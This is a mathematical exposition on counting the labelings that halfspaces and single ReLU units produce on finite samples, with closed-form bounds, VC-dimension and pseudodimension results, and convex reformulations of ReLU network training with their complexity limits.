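In any dimension d, the lemma's bound exceeds the true number of labelings by exactly C(n−1, d+1). When n is much larger than d, the bound is too large by a factor of about n/(2(d+1)), so it grows one power of n faster than the true number.

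The lemma's bound exceeds the exact count because it does not use a symmetry of halfspaces. Reversing the signs of w and b swaps the two labels, so if halfspaces produce a labeling, they also produce its opposite. On d + 2 points in general position, halfspaces miss exactly two labelings, the one from Radon's theorem and its opposite, while the lemma guarantees only that at least one is missed.

Combining this symmetry with the lemma recovers the exact bound. Half of the labelings give a fixed sample point x the label 1. On the other n − 1 points, these labelings shatter no set of d + 1 points. If they did, their opposites would give every labeling of that set with x labeled 0, so halfspaces would shatter the set together with x, a total of d + 2 points, which is impossible. By the lemma, at most Φ(n−1, d) labelings give x the label 1, so there are at most 2·Φ(n−1, d) labelings in total.

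The effect of this difference on an error bound depends on d, because the bound uses the logarithm of the count. With n = 10,000 points in the plane, the natural logarithm is 18.4 for the exact count and 25.8 for the lemma's bound. The error margin grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm, so using the lemma widens it by about 18%. With d = 10 the logarithms are 77.7 and 83.8, and the margin widens by only about 4%. Multiplying the counts of many units multiplies both logarithms by the number of units, so the relative loss stays the same. There is little reason to use the lemma for halfspaces, since the exact formula is no harder to compute. The lemma is useful for classes whose exact count is unknown.

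### Samples with fewer labelings

Points drawn independently from a distribution with a density are in general position with probability 1. Real data often are not, because of repeated values, yes-or-no features or columns that depend on one another, and each of these lowers the number of labelings.

Suppose three of four points in the plane lie on a line. Halfspaces produce 6 labelings of those three, and each extends to the fourth point in both ways, because the boundary can rotate about the point where it crosses the line. This gives 12 labelings, while four points in general position have 14. The eight corners of a cube are not in general position either, since four of them lie on each face, and halfspaces produce 104 labelings of them instead of 128.

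Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, bound the number of labelings that homogeneous halfspaces produce on n points. The bounds depend on the rank r of the points, which is the dimension of their span, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s equals r, the count is exactly R(n, r). If s is smaller than r but not zero, the count lies strictly between R(n, s) and R(n, r). For the four points with three on a line, appending a 1 to each point gives s = 2 and r = 3, and the count of 12 lies between R(4, 2) = 8 and R(4, 3) = 14.

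The upper bound depends on the rank r of the data, not on the number of input coordinates. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proves this with the singular value decomposition. Let X be the matrix with one row per sample point and one column per coordinate. The decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where U has r columns. The values w·x on the sample are then Xw = Uw′, where w′ = ΣVᵀw has r entries and takes every possible value as w varies. The labelings of the original points are therefore the labelings of the n rows of U, which are points in r dimensions, so there are at most 2·Φ(n−1, r−1) of them.

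For halfspaces with a bias, we add a column of ones to X before taking the rank. If the points lie on a flat of dimension m, such as a line (m = 1) or a plane (m = 2), this gives 2·Φ(n−1, m). For example, a thousand points with 100 coordinates each have up to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴⁰ labelings, but only about 1.65 × 10¹³ if they all lie on a five-dimensional flat. The column of ones adds nothing to the rank if other columns already sum to it, as they do when they encode a category with a 1 in the column for the right category and 0 in the others.

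Arbitrarily small noise can undo this reduction by moving the points off the five-dimensional flat and into general position, which restores the full count. The extra labelings come from boundaries that separate points by their noise, but the count still includes them.

Restricting the data to a low-dimensional curved surface may not reduce the number of halfspace labelings at all. For example, distinct points on the one-dimensional curve (t, t², …, t^d) have as many labelings as the same number of points in d dimensions can have. The dimension of the data's span limits the count, so a low-dimensional surface that spans many dimensions gives little or no reduction.

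### Capacity

For n points in general position, homogeneous halfspaces in D dimensions realize a fraction R(n,D)/2ⁿ of all labelings. This fraction is 1 when n ≤ D and exactly one half when n = 2D. At n = 2D the formula gives R(n,D) = 2·Φ(2D−1, D−1), where Φ(2D−1, D−1) counts the subsets of 2D − 1 things with at most D − 1 elements. These are exactly half of all subsets, because taking complements pairs them with the subsets that have at least D elements. The table of R(n,D) includes this case for D = 1 (2 of 4 labelings), D = 2 (8 of 16) and D = 3 (32 of 64).

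Cover called 2D the separating capacity of a linear threshold unit with D weights, or two patterns per weight. A halfspace on d inputs with a bias has D = d + 1 weights, so its capacity on 10 inputs is 22 patterns.

Suppose points arrive one at a time with random labels, and we stop when no homogeneous halfspace fits them all. Cover showed that the number of points fitted before stopping has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get D heads, which is 2D on average.

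The drop around 2D becomes sharper relative to 2D as D grows. Orhan approximates the realizable fraction by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (2D − n)/√n, so the drop is about √n points wide. For D = 11, the exact fraction is 94% at 16 points, 50% at 22 and 2.5% at 33. For D = 1,000, the fraction is about 1 in 100,000 at 2,200 points, which is 10% above the capacity.

Chvátal and colleagues prove that for any set of points in d dimensions, in general position or not, the probability that a halfspace with a bias can realize a random labeling shrinks exponentially in d once the number of points exceeds 2d by a fixed percentage. They apply this to networks of d threshold units that update their 0-or-1 states together, each unit reading the whole previous state. In any sequence of states from such a network, some halfspace predicts a given unit's next value from the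 current state. If the bits are random and the sequence is long enough, such a halfspace almost never exists. An efficient algorithm can check whether one exists, so it can distinguish long runs of these networks from random bits.

The capacity of a homogeneous halfspace is twice its VC dimension. The capacity describes typical samples, while the VC dimension depends on the most favorable sample. The factor of two is specific to a single unit. Kowalczyk shows that the VC dimension exceeds the capacity for networks with enough threshold units in the first layer.

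The structure of the data changes the capacity too. Häberle and Bölcskei consider data made up of pieces that span different numbers of dimensions. They find that the capacity is twice the smallest of those numbers, because their definition has to hold for almost every sample, including samples that fall entirely within the lowest-dimensional piece.

Rotondo and colleagues count only labelings that give the same label to both members of a pair, such as two views of one object. For large D, the capacity is about 2D pairs when the members of each pair are nearly identical, D pairs when they are perpendicular, and 2D/3 pairs when they point in nearly opposite directions. They approximate some quantities by averages, but in simulations with D as small as 5 the capacity differed from the formula by less than 1%.

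Cover also used the recursion to ask when a labeled sample determines the label of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some homogeneous halfspaces that fit the sample label it 1 and others label it 0. Of the R(n, D) realizable labelings of the sample, R(n, D−1) leave the new point ambiguous, so if all realizable labelings are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is R(n, D−1)/R(n, D). For D = 11 it is about 66% at the capacity of 22 points and still about 10% at 110 points. Cover noted that this calculation ignores that, in practical problems, points of the same category tend to cluster together and training algorithms tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories.

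## Replacing the binomial sum by a usable formula

Bounding a network means multiplying many sums of the form Φ(n,v) and then solving an inequality for n or v, which is awkward to do with sums of binomial coefficients. The formulas below make this algebra easier. They aren't needed to compute Φ(n,v), which a computer can evaluate exactly in an instant, even for n and v in the thousands. Each formula is an upper bound on Φ(n,v) that holds only for certain n and v. Sizes are in bits, meaning base-2 logarithms, so the set of all 2ⁿ labelings has a size of n bits.

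### Powers of n

The simplest bound is

Φ(n,v) ≤ nᵛ + 1, for all n ≥ 1 and v ≥ 0.

For v ≥ 1, there are nᵛ lists of v points from a sample of n points, with repeats allowed. Every nonempty set of at most v points is the set of entries of at least one list, so there are at most nᵛ + 1 sets of at most v points, including the empty set. If n and v are both at least 2, the bound improves to nᵛ, because some sets come from more than one list. *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) states both versions. The conditions on the second are easy to forget. For example, *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) gives n² as a bound for intervals, which is correct for n ≥ 2, but intervals produce two labelings of a single point, where n² is 1.

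This is a poor estimate because it counts nearly every set of v points once for each order in which they can be listed. For v = 11 there are about 40 million orders, which add about 25 bits.

### Dividing by v

The usual closed form is

Φ(n,v) ≤ (en/v)ᵛ, for n ≥ v ≥ 1,

where e ≈ 2.718. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, and Kanade prove it the same way. Multiply the term C(n,i) by (n/v)^(v−i), which is at least 1 because n ≥ v and i ≤ v. Taking out the common factor (n/v)ᵛ leaves the sum of C(n,i)·(v/n)^i for i from 0 to v. Extending that sum to i = n only adds positive terms, and by the binomial theorem the full sum is (1 + v/n)ⁿ. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, this is at most eᵛ, and therefore

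Φ(n,v) ≤ (n/v)ᵛ·(1 + v/n)ⁿ ≤ (en/v)ᵛ.

*Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018) notes that the sum is also at least (n/v)ᵛ, so the closed form is too large by a factor of at most eᵛ, or 1.44v bits. The actual factor is usually much smaller. When n is much larger than v, the sum is close to nᵛ/v!, so by Stirling's approximation, v! ≈ √(2πv)·(v/e)ᵛ, the closed form is too large by a factor of about √(2πv). For v = 11 that is about 3 bits. Blumer et al. prove a bound between the sum and the closed form, 2nᵛ/v!, under the same condition n ≥ v ≥ 1.

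The closed form is correct but useless when n is only slightly larger than v, because it exceeds 2ⁿ until n reaches about 3.05v. The sum drops below 2ⁿ as soon as n exceeds v.

### The entropy bound

The binary entropy H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) measures, in bits, the uncertainty in the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It gives

Φ(n,v) ≤ 2^(nH(v/n)), for 1 ≤ v ≤ n/2.

The proof uses n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p = v/n. A particular sequence with i heads has probability pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Since p is at most 1/2, sequences with fewer heads are at least as likely, so each of the Φ(n,v) sequences with at most v heads has probability at least pᵛ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵛ = 2^(−nH(p)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so Φ(n,v) ≤ 2^(nH(p)). *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) gives this argument in terms of the binomial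 theorem.

*Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) derives the bound directly from entropy. A set chosen uniformly at random from those with at most v points has entropy log₂Φ(n,v). This is at most the sum of the entropies of n yes-or-no variables, each recording whether the set contains a particular point. Each point is in the set with probability at most v/n, so each variable contributes at most H(v/n).

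The entropy bound is never worse than (en/v)ᵛ in its range, because it equals (n/v)ᵛ·(1 + v/(n−v))ⁿ⁻ᵛ, and the second factor is less than eᵛ. The two bounds nearly agree when v is a small fraction of n. But for n = 1,000 and v = 300, the entropy bound is 881.3 bits and (en/v)ᵛ is 953.9 bits, compared with 876.9 bits for the sum itself.

The condition v ≤ n/2 is necessary because at v = n the entropy is 0, so the formula gives 1 instead of 2ⁿ. *VC bounds on the cardinality of nearly orthogonal function classes* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Mossel, 2010) shows that 0.98 times the entropy bound is still valid, which lowers the bound by only 0.03 bits. When v is less than n/4, a step in the proof allows the factor 0.98 to be replaced by 1.5/√(2πv(1−v/n)), which lowers the bound by about 2.5 bits for n = 1,000 and v = 11.

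### Halfspaces on 10 inputs and 1,000 points

Halfspaces on 10 inputs have VC dimension 11, so the formulas apply with v = 11. Cover's exact count, 2·Φ(n−1, d), has closed forms of its own, which are better:

2·Φ(n−1, d) ≤ 2nᵈ/d! ≤ (en/d)ᵈ, for n ≥ d ≥ 1.

The first inequality follows by induction on n, using the recursion Φ(n−1,d) = Φ(n−2,d) + Φ(n−2,d−1). Expanding nᵈ as ((n−1) + 1)ᵈ shows that nᵈ/d! is at least (n−1)ᵈ/d! + (n−1)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, which gives the induction step. The induction starts at n = d, where the sum is 2^(d−1). This is at most dᵈ/d!, because both equal 1 at d = 1, and increasing d by one doubles the sum and multiplies dᵈ/d! by (1 + 1/d)ᵈ, which is at least 2. The second inequality holds because d! is at least √(2πd)·(d/e)ᵈ, and √(2πd) is greater than 2.

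| Count or bound for d = 10, n = 1,000 | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact count, 2·Φ(999, 10) | 78.8 |
| 2n¹⁰/10! | 78.9 |
| (en/10)¹⁰ | 80.9 |
| Φ(1000, 11) | 84.3 |
| 2n¹¹/11! | 85.4 |
| Entropy bound, 2^(nH(11/1000)) | 87.4 |
| (en/11)¹¹ | 87.4 |
| n¹¹ | 109.6 |
| All labelings, 2ⁿ | 1,000 |

Every formula in the table gives far fewer than the trivial 1,000 bits. Compared with the exact count of halfspace labelings, (en/11)¹¹ widens the error margin by about 5% and n¹¹ by about 18%. The closed forms with exponent 10 are smaller than even the exact sum Φ(1000, 11) because they are derived from the exact count rather than from the lemma.

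*Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (Camaño, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) gives the VC dimension of halfspaces with a threshold on r inputs as r, when it is r + 1. Its bound of (ek/r)ʳ on the number of ways these halfspaces can label k points, for k ≥ r, is still correct.

### Which formula to choose

An error bound contains the logarithm of the count, so a constant factor in the count barely matters, while the division by v can matter a great deal. Sutherland's version shows both effects. For a class of VC dimension v and a sample of n ≥ v points, the largest amount by which any function's true error exceeds its training error is, on average over samples, at most

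√( (2v/n)·(ln n + 1 − ln v) ).

With v = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.813. A count a thousand times larger would raise it only to 0.814. Sutherland notes that for v ≥ 3 the bracket can be simplified to ln n, which is equivalent to bounding the count by nᵛ. This raises the bound on the difference between the two error rates to 1.36, which is vacuous because that difference never exceeds 1.

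When n and v are known numbers, computing the sum itself is best, or the exact count if one is known. For algebra, (en/v)ᵛ is the standard choice, and the entropy bound is worth the extra trouble when v is a sizable fraction of n. The bound nᵛ + 1 is fine for showing polynomial growth, but not for a numerical guarantee.

### From a bound on the count back to the VC dimension

A bound on the growth function also limits the VC dimension. If a class shatters n points, any valid bound B(n) on the growth function must be at least 2ⁿ. The VC dimension is therefore at most the largest n for which 2ⁿ ≤ B(n). Researchers use this to bound the VC dimension of networks, where counting activation patterns is easier than finding shattered sets.

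For halfspaces on 10 inputs, the exact count of labelings gives the correct VC dimension, v = 11, because it equals 2ⁿ up to n = 11 and is smaller from n = 12 on. The closed form (en/11)¹¹ stays above 2ⁿ through n = 33, so it gives only v ≤ 33, and n¹¹ gives v ≤ 66. Even (en/10)¹⁰, which is within about 2 bits of the exact count at n = 1,000, gives only v ≤ 30. The VC dimension depends on the counts at small n, where the closed forms are loosest.

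### The inversion lemma

For a network with t layers, the bound on the count is typically 2ᵗ(mr/w)ʷ, where m is the number of sample points, w is a total of parameter counts and r grows with the number of units. The inequality 2ᵐ ≤ 2ᵗ(mr/w)ʷ has m in both an exponent and a base, so it cannot be solved for m by ordinary algebra. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses the following lemma.

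**Lemma.** If 2ᵐ ≤ 2ᵗ(mr/w)ʷ with r ≥ 16, m ≥ w ≥ t ≥ 0 and w > 0, then m ≤ t + w·log₂(2r·log₂r).

To prove it, let M be the claimed bound, t + w·log₂(2r·log₂r), and let f(x) = x − t − w·log₂(xr/w). Taking base-2 logarithms of the hypothesis gives f(m) ≤ 0, so m ≤ M if f is positive for every x > M. This holds if f is increasing from M onward and f(M) ≥ 0.

The derivative of f is 1 − w/(x·ln 2), which is positive once x exceeds w/ln 2, about 1.44w. Since r ≥ 16, 2r·log₂r is at least 128, so M is at least 7w and f increases from M onward.

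Substituting M into f gives

f(M) = w·log₂(2r·log₂r) − w·log₂(Mr/w),

which is at least 0 exactly when 2·log₂r ≥ M/w. Writing out M/w as t/w + 1 + log₂r + log₂(log₂r) turns this into

log₂r − log₂(log₂r) ≥ 1 + t/w.

Because t ≤ w, the right side is at most 2, so it suffices that r/log₂r ≥ 4. This ratio is 4 at r = 16 and increases with r from there, which completes the proof. The last step of the printed proof has r² instead of r, which hides the reason for the condition r ≥ 16.

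A growth bound that is valid only for m ≥ w still bounds the VC dimension with no extra conditions. If m < w, the conclusion holds anyway because M ≥ 7w.

For t = 2, w = 100 and r = 64, we have log₂r = 6 and 2r·log₂r = 768, whose base-2 logarithm is about 9.585, so the lemma gives m ≤ 960. The largest m that satisfies the inequality, found numerically, is 922, so the lemma's bound is about 4% too high here.

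The lemma can fail without the condition r ≥ 16. The bound (en/11)¹¹ for halfspaces has the lemma's form with t = 0, w = 11 and r = e, which is far too small. Applying the lemma anyway would give m ≤ 32.7, but m = 33 satisfies the inequality 2ᵐ ≤ (em/11)¹¹.

### Common mistakes

The formula (en/v)ᵛ is meant for n ≥ v, and for n ≤ v the right value is 2ⁿ. It is easy to misuse the formula with networks, whose VC dimension v often exceeds the number n of training examples. For v = 1,000 and n = 200, it gives a number with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point, while the class may produce all 2²⁰⁰ labelings. The formula's logarithm is negative when n is below v/e, which makes the mistake easy to spot, but the formula is already too small once n falls below about 0.53v.

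Three points in the plane have 2·Φ(2,2) = 8 halfspace labelings, and dropping the factor 2 would give 4. This loses one bit per halfspace, so a product over 50 halfspaces would lose 50 bits. The closed form (en/d)ᵈ already includes the 2, while nᵈ/d! does not. In the inversion lemma, the factor 2ᵗ adds t to the final bound.

**Mixing natural and binary logarithms.** The logarithm of (en/11)¹¹ is 87.4 in base 2 and 60.6 in base e. Error bounds derived from Hoeffding's inequality use the natural logarithm, so putting the base-2 value into them makes the margin about 20% wider than necessary, but the bound still holds. Using natural logarithms in the inversion lemma, which requires binary ones, can give a false bound. In the example above it would give m ≤ 629, although m = 922 satisfies the inequality.

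## From a halfspace to a single ReLU unit

A ReLU unit is on exactly where the halfspace with the same w and b outputs 1, so it has at most 2·Φ(n−1, d) activation patterns on n sample points in d dimensions. It can still produce infinitely many outputs on those points, because doubling w and b doubles every output and leaves the pattern unchanged. The outputs therefore need separate treatment.

### One linear formula per pattern

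Let sᵢ be 1 if the unit is on at the sample point xᵢ and 0 if it is off. The output at xᵢ is sᵢ·(w·xᵢ + b). For a fixed pattern the sᵢ are constants, so the outputs are linear in (w, b).

The settings of (w, b) that give a particular pattern are those with w·xᵢ + b > 0 at the points where the unit is on and w·xᵢ + b ≤ 0 at the others. They form a convex cone, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. For a fixed pattern the outputs are linear in (w, b), so they also form a convex cone, and the possible outputs on the sample are a finite union of these cones, one for each pattern. The output cones have at most d + 1 dimensions each and do not overlap, because the positive entries of an output vector determine its pattern. For 1,000 points with 10 inputs, there are up to 5.3 × 10²³ cones of at most 11 dimensions each, in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

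Take the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. One unit has six patterns on them.

| Pattern | Possible outputs at 0, 1, 2 | Dimension of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 100 | (p, 0, 0) with p > 0 | 1 |
| 001 | (0, 0, r) with r > 0 | 1 |
| 110 | (p, q, 0) with q > 0 and p ≥ 2q | 2 |
| 011 | (0, q, r) with q > 0 and r ≥ 2q | 2 |
| 111 | (p, q, r), all positive, with p + r = 2q | 2 |

The pattern 110 occurs, but the outputs (1, 1, 0) do not, because a unit that outputs 1 at both 0 and 1 is constant and so also outputs 1 at 2. The union of the cones is not convex. It contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but their midpoint (½, 0, ½) would need the pattern 101, which does not occur.

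Even one unit is hard to fit because we don't know which cone to search. Within a single cone, finding the outputs closest to the targets is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. If some unit fits nonnegative targets exactly, the targets give the pattern, because w·xᵢ + b must equal the target wherever it is positive and be at most 0 wherever it is 0. A linear program can find such weights. This method doesn't work when the targets are noisy.

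### The pseudodimension of one unit

We label a point 1 if the ReLU unit's output exceeds a threshold t. For t ≥ 0, max(0, w·x + b) > t holds exactly when w·x + (b − t) > 0, which defines a halfspace with the bias lowered by t. For t < 0, every point gets the label 1. If all points share the same threshold, a ReLU unit therefore produces only halfspace labelings.

In regression, where the targets are real numbers, letting the threshold vary from point to point is useful. The pseudodimension of a class of real-valued functions is the largest m for which there are points x₁, …, xₘ and thresholds t₁, …, tₘ such that the class produces all 2ᵐ labelings, where a function f in the class gives xᵢ the label 1 if f(xᵢ) > tᵢ and 0 otherwise. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) uses this definition.

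One ReLU unit has pseudodimension d + 1. The pseudodimension is at least d + 1 because, with all thresholds at 0, the unit produces every halfspace labeling, and halfspaces shatter some set of d + 1 points.

For the upper bound, take any d + 2 points with thresholds. If some threshold is negative, its point never gets the label 0, so we can assume that all are nonnegative. The label of xᵢ is then 1 exactly when w·xᵢ + b − tᵢ > 0. As in the proof that halfspaces cannot shatter d + 2 points, there are numbers αᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of αᵢxᵢ is the zero vector and the sum of the αᵢ is zero. Consider

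c = the sum of αᵢ·(w·xᵢ + b − tᵢ).

The terms with w and b cancel, so c = −Σαᵢtᵢ, which is the same for every unit. If some unit labels the points with αᵢ > 0 as 1 and the rest as 0, then c is positive. If some unit labels the points with αᵢ < 0 as 1 and the rest as 0, then c is negative. Since c cannot be both, at least one of these two labelings is impossible.

ReLU units have the same dimension as halfspaces but can produce more labelings. On the points 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds 0, 1 and 0, a unit produces every labeling except 010, for a total of seven. Halfspaces produce six, because they cannot produce 101 either. In the space of settings (w, b), the unit's boundaries w·xᵢ + b = tᵢ no longer all pass through the origin. In general position, n such hyperplanes cut this (d+1)-dimensional space into Φ(n, d+1) regions, which equals the Sauer–Shelah bound. The halfspace count is smaller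 because reversing the signs of w and b swaps a halfspace's labels, a symmetry that fails when the thresholds are nonzero. A regression bound should therefore use Φ(n, d+1) for a unit, while a bound on activation patterns can use the smaller 2·Φ(n−1, d).

*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves that networks with one-dimensional input and one hidden layer of k ReLU units have VC dimension k + 1. For a single unit this is 2, which equals d + 1 with d = 1, even though the class also has an output weight and an output bias.

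### Ties

A tie is a sample point with w·x + b = 0. The unit outputs 0 there whether we call it on or off, so the choice affects only the recorded pattern. If "on" means a positive output, a tied unit is off. Papers on convex training usually call it on, defining the pattern by w·x + b ≥ 0.

If the unit has a bias b, both conventions give the same set of patterns, because a slight change in b can turn all the tied points on, or all of them off, without changing the rest.

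Without a bias, the strict and weak inequalities can give different sets of patterns. Suppose the data contain both x and −x. If w·x is not zero, the unit is on at exactly one of them, which gives the patterns 10 and 01. If w·x is zero, the pattern is 00 under the strict inequality and 11 under the weak one. Each convention therefore gives three patterns, even though the two points define only one hyperplane in weight space and so only two regions. With a bias, all four patterns occur.

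If the weights can take either sign, the conventions w·x > 0 and w·x ≥ 0 give the same number of patterns, because w·x ≥ 0 holds exactly when (−w)·x > 0 fails. Each pattern under one convention is therefore the complement of a pattern under the other. The counts can differ if the signs of the weights are restricted. For the single point x = 1 and a weight w ≥ 0, the strict inequality gives two patterns and the weak one gives only one.

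The zero vector ties with every point. Take three points in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart around the origin, and no bias. Nonzero weights give six patterns, which matches the formula 2·Φ(2, 1). Setting w = 0 adds a seventh, in which every point is on under the weak inequality. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) excludes the zero vector and so counts six. Pilanci and Ergen allow it and bound the number of patterns by the same formula, which is then one too small for these points. The error is harmless because only the zero vector gives the extra pattern, and a unit with zero weights outputs zero.

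For points in general position, only w = 0 can produce extra patterns. A nonzero w is orthogonal to at most d − 1 such points, and these are linearly independent, so a small change in w can move each of them to whichever side we choose.

Liang and colleagues record a tie as a third value alongside on and off. They prove that the distinct directions their network's hidden units settle into have different three-valued patterns on the training data.

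### Training as a convex program

Pilanci and Ergen used the finite list of patterns to rewrite the training problem for a whole network. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units without biases and outputs Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x), where uⱼ and aⱼ are the input and output weights of unit j. Training minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus a weight penalty, (β/2)·Σⱼ(‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²). This problem is not convex because of the ReLU and the products of uⱼ and aⱼ.

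The argument for the rewriting has three steps.

1. Multiplying uⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by it leaves the output unchanged. The cheapest such rescaling lowers the unit's penalty to β·‖uⱼ‖·|aⱼ|. We can therefore describe the unit by one vector, z = |aⱼ|·uⱼ, and the sign of aⱼ, with penalty β‖z‖.
2. Once we fix the pattern s of the unit, its output at xᵢ is ± sᵢ·(xᵢ·z), which is linear in z. The vector z must satisfy xᵢ·z ≥ 0 where sᵢ = 1 and xᵢ·z ≤ 0 where sᵢ = 0. Tied points satisfy both conditions, which is safe because the output there is 0 anyway.
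3. Two units with the same pattern and the same output sign can merge into one by adding their vectors. The sum stays in the same cone, the outputs add, and the penalty does not rise, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

One vector for each pattern and sign is therefore enough. Call these vectors p_s for positive and q_s for negative output weights. The network's prediction at xᵢ becomes the sum over all patterns s of sᵢ·xᵢ·(p_s − q_s), and training becomes the problem of minimizing

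½·(sum of squared errors) + β·(sum over s of ‖p_s‖ + ‖q_s‖)

subject to the cone conditions in step 2. This is a convex program, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. Turning a solution back into a network takes one hidden unit for each nonzero vector. The two problems have the same minimum as long as k is at least the number of nonzero vectors in some solution, and Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, note that n + 1 units always suffice. A narrower network may do worse than the program's optimum.

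The merging step depends on the penalty. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) also controls how fast the network's output can change, and its program lets a pattern appear several times. According to the paper, repeats make little difference under the ordinary squared penalty.

For P patterns and d inputs, the program has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen bound P by 2·Φ(n−1, r−1), where r is the rank of the data, and then bound that by the closed form 2r(e(n−1)/r)^r. The first bound grows like n^(r−1) and the second like n^r. For r = 11 and n = 1,000, the second is about 8,700 times as large as the first.

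*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) uses the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0) as an example. Without a bias, one unit has only four patterns on them, because the first two points lie in the same direction from the origin, so the unit is active on both or on neither. Adding a bias raises the rank of the data matrix by at most 1. Ergen and Pilanci call the resulting increase in patterns slight and give one new pattern as an example. Here the number doubles to eight, because the three points do not lie on a line and halfspaces with a bias shatter them.

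The program is practical in low dimension. For 100 points in the plane and units with a bias, 9,902 patterns give 59,412 variables and about two million inequalities. For 1,000 points with 10 inputs, it would have about 10²⁵ variables. Small filters in image networks keep the rank low. For example, the rank is 9 for a filter that covers a 3-by-3 patch of one channel. Ergen and Pilanci point out that the running time is then polynomial in the number of patches, but this can still be far too slow, since a thousand patches have up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns.

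Ergen and Pilanci prove that every stationary point of the original problem, where gradient descent makes no further progress, is a global minimum of the convex program restricted to the patterns of the network's units at that point. So if training stops at a poor solution, the weights are already the best for those patterns, and improving the solution requires different patterns.

### Can a search over patterns be avoided?

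For a single unit with a bias, an exact method goes through all the patterns, of which there are at most about n^d, and solves a convex problem for each. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, proved that this is hard to improve. They encode, as a training problem, the problem of choosing one vertex from each of k color groups in a graph so that all k vertices are connected to each other (a clique).

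The construction gives each color two coordinates and places that color's vertices on a circle in those coordinates, with target 1. For every pair of vertices that cannot both belong to the clique, it adds many copies of their midpoint, with target 0. A unit that outputs 1 at both vertices also outputs 1 at the midpoint, so it is wrong on every copy. A unit can therefore fit k vertices without these errors only if they form a clique. The data have 2k dimensions, so a fast method for low-dimensional data would find small cliques quickly.

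Froese and colleagues concluded that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, no algorithm runs in time F(d)·n^(o(d)) for any computable function F, where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-term clauses, takes time exponential in the number of variables. ETH is false, because OpenAI released a faster algorithm on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later.

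The refutation removes the support for the exponent, but it doesn't affect the proof by Froese and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d. W[1]-hardness means that an algorithm running in time F(d)·n^c, with the same c for every d, would give an algorithm of the same form for finding cliques, which most researchers consider impossible. If they are right, the power of n must grow with d, though it might grow only like √d, for example.

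Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a proposed replacement for ETH, the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which would again exclude time F(k)·n^(o(k)) for finding cliques. Since the reduction only doubles k, the hypothesis would also restore the original conclusion about ReLU units. The new 3-SAT algorithms have no practical effect here. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

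### Sampling the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggested drawing random weight vectors, keeping the patterns they produce, and solving the smaller program. Leaving out patterns can raise the minimum but not lower it, and every solution of the smaller program still corresponds to a network. In their experiments, this often gave better results than training with backpropagation, the standard method.

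Ergen and Pilanci later bounded how many random draws are enough to find every pattern. If θ is the probability that a random vector lands in the smallest cone, then N draws miss a particular cone with probability at most exp(−θN). By the union bound, ln(P/ε)/θ draws find all P patterns with probability at least 1 − ε. For their three points without a bias, θ is 1/8, so 36 draws suffice for 95% confidence. Their own illustration uses the angle in radians, π/4, instead of this probability, which would give 6 draws, but 6 draws miss a given one of the smallest cones with probability 45%. Since θ is at most 1/P, the bound always requires more draws than there are patterns.

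A useful sample of patterns therefore has to work even though it misses most of them. One approach is to take the patterns from a low-rank approximation of the data. For squared error, Ergen and Pilanci prove that this multiplies the minimum of the training objective by at most (1 + σ/β)², where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation drops and β is the penalty. The guarantee is good if the data are nearly low-rank, but it weakens when β is small. At σ = β, it allows an objective four times the optimum.

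Kim and Pilanci give a guarantee for random patterns without this approximation. They assume data with independent Gaussian entries and n proportional to d, and sample a number of patterns that grows with ln n or with the number of units in the optimal network, whichever is larger. With high probability, the minimum over the sampled patterns is at most a constant times √(ln 2n) times the true minimum. The constant is unspecified and real data are rarely Gaussian, so we can't use the theorem to tell how close a particular run gets. In their experiment with 300 points in 10 dimensions, sampling about 30 of the roughly 10¹⁷ possible patterns brought the objective close to its best value.

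Restricting the units also shortens the list. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which leaves few enough patterns to solve the program exactly on large datasets. If each unit has no bias and uses only 2 of 100 inputs, then 1,000 points have at most 9.9 million patterns, because there are 4,950 pairs of inputs and each pair gives up to 2,000 patterns. Without the limit on inputs, the maximum is about 1.4 × 10¹³⁹.

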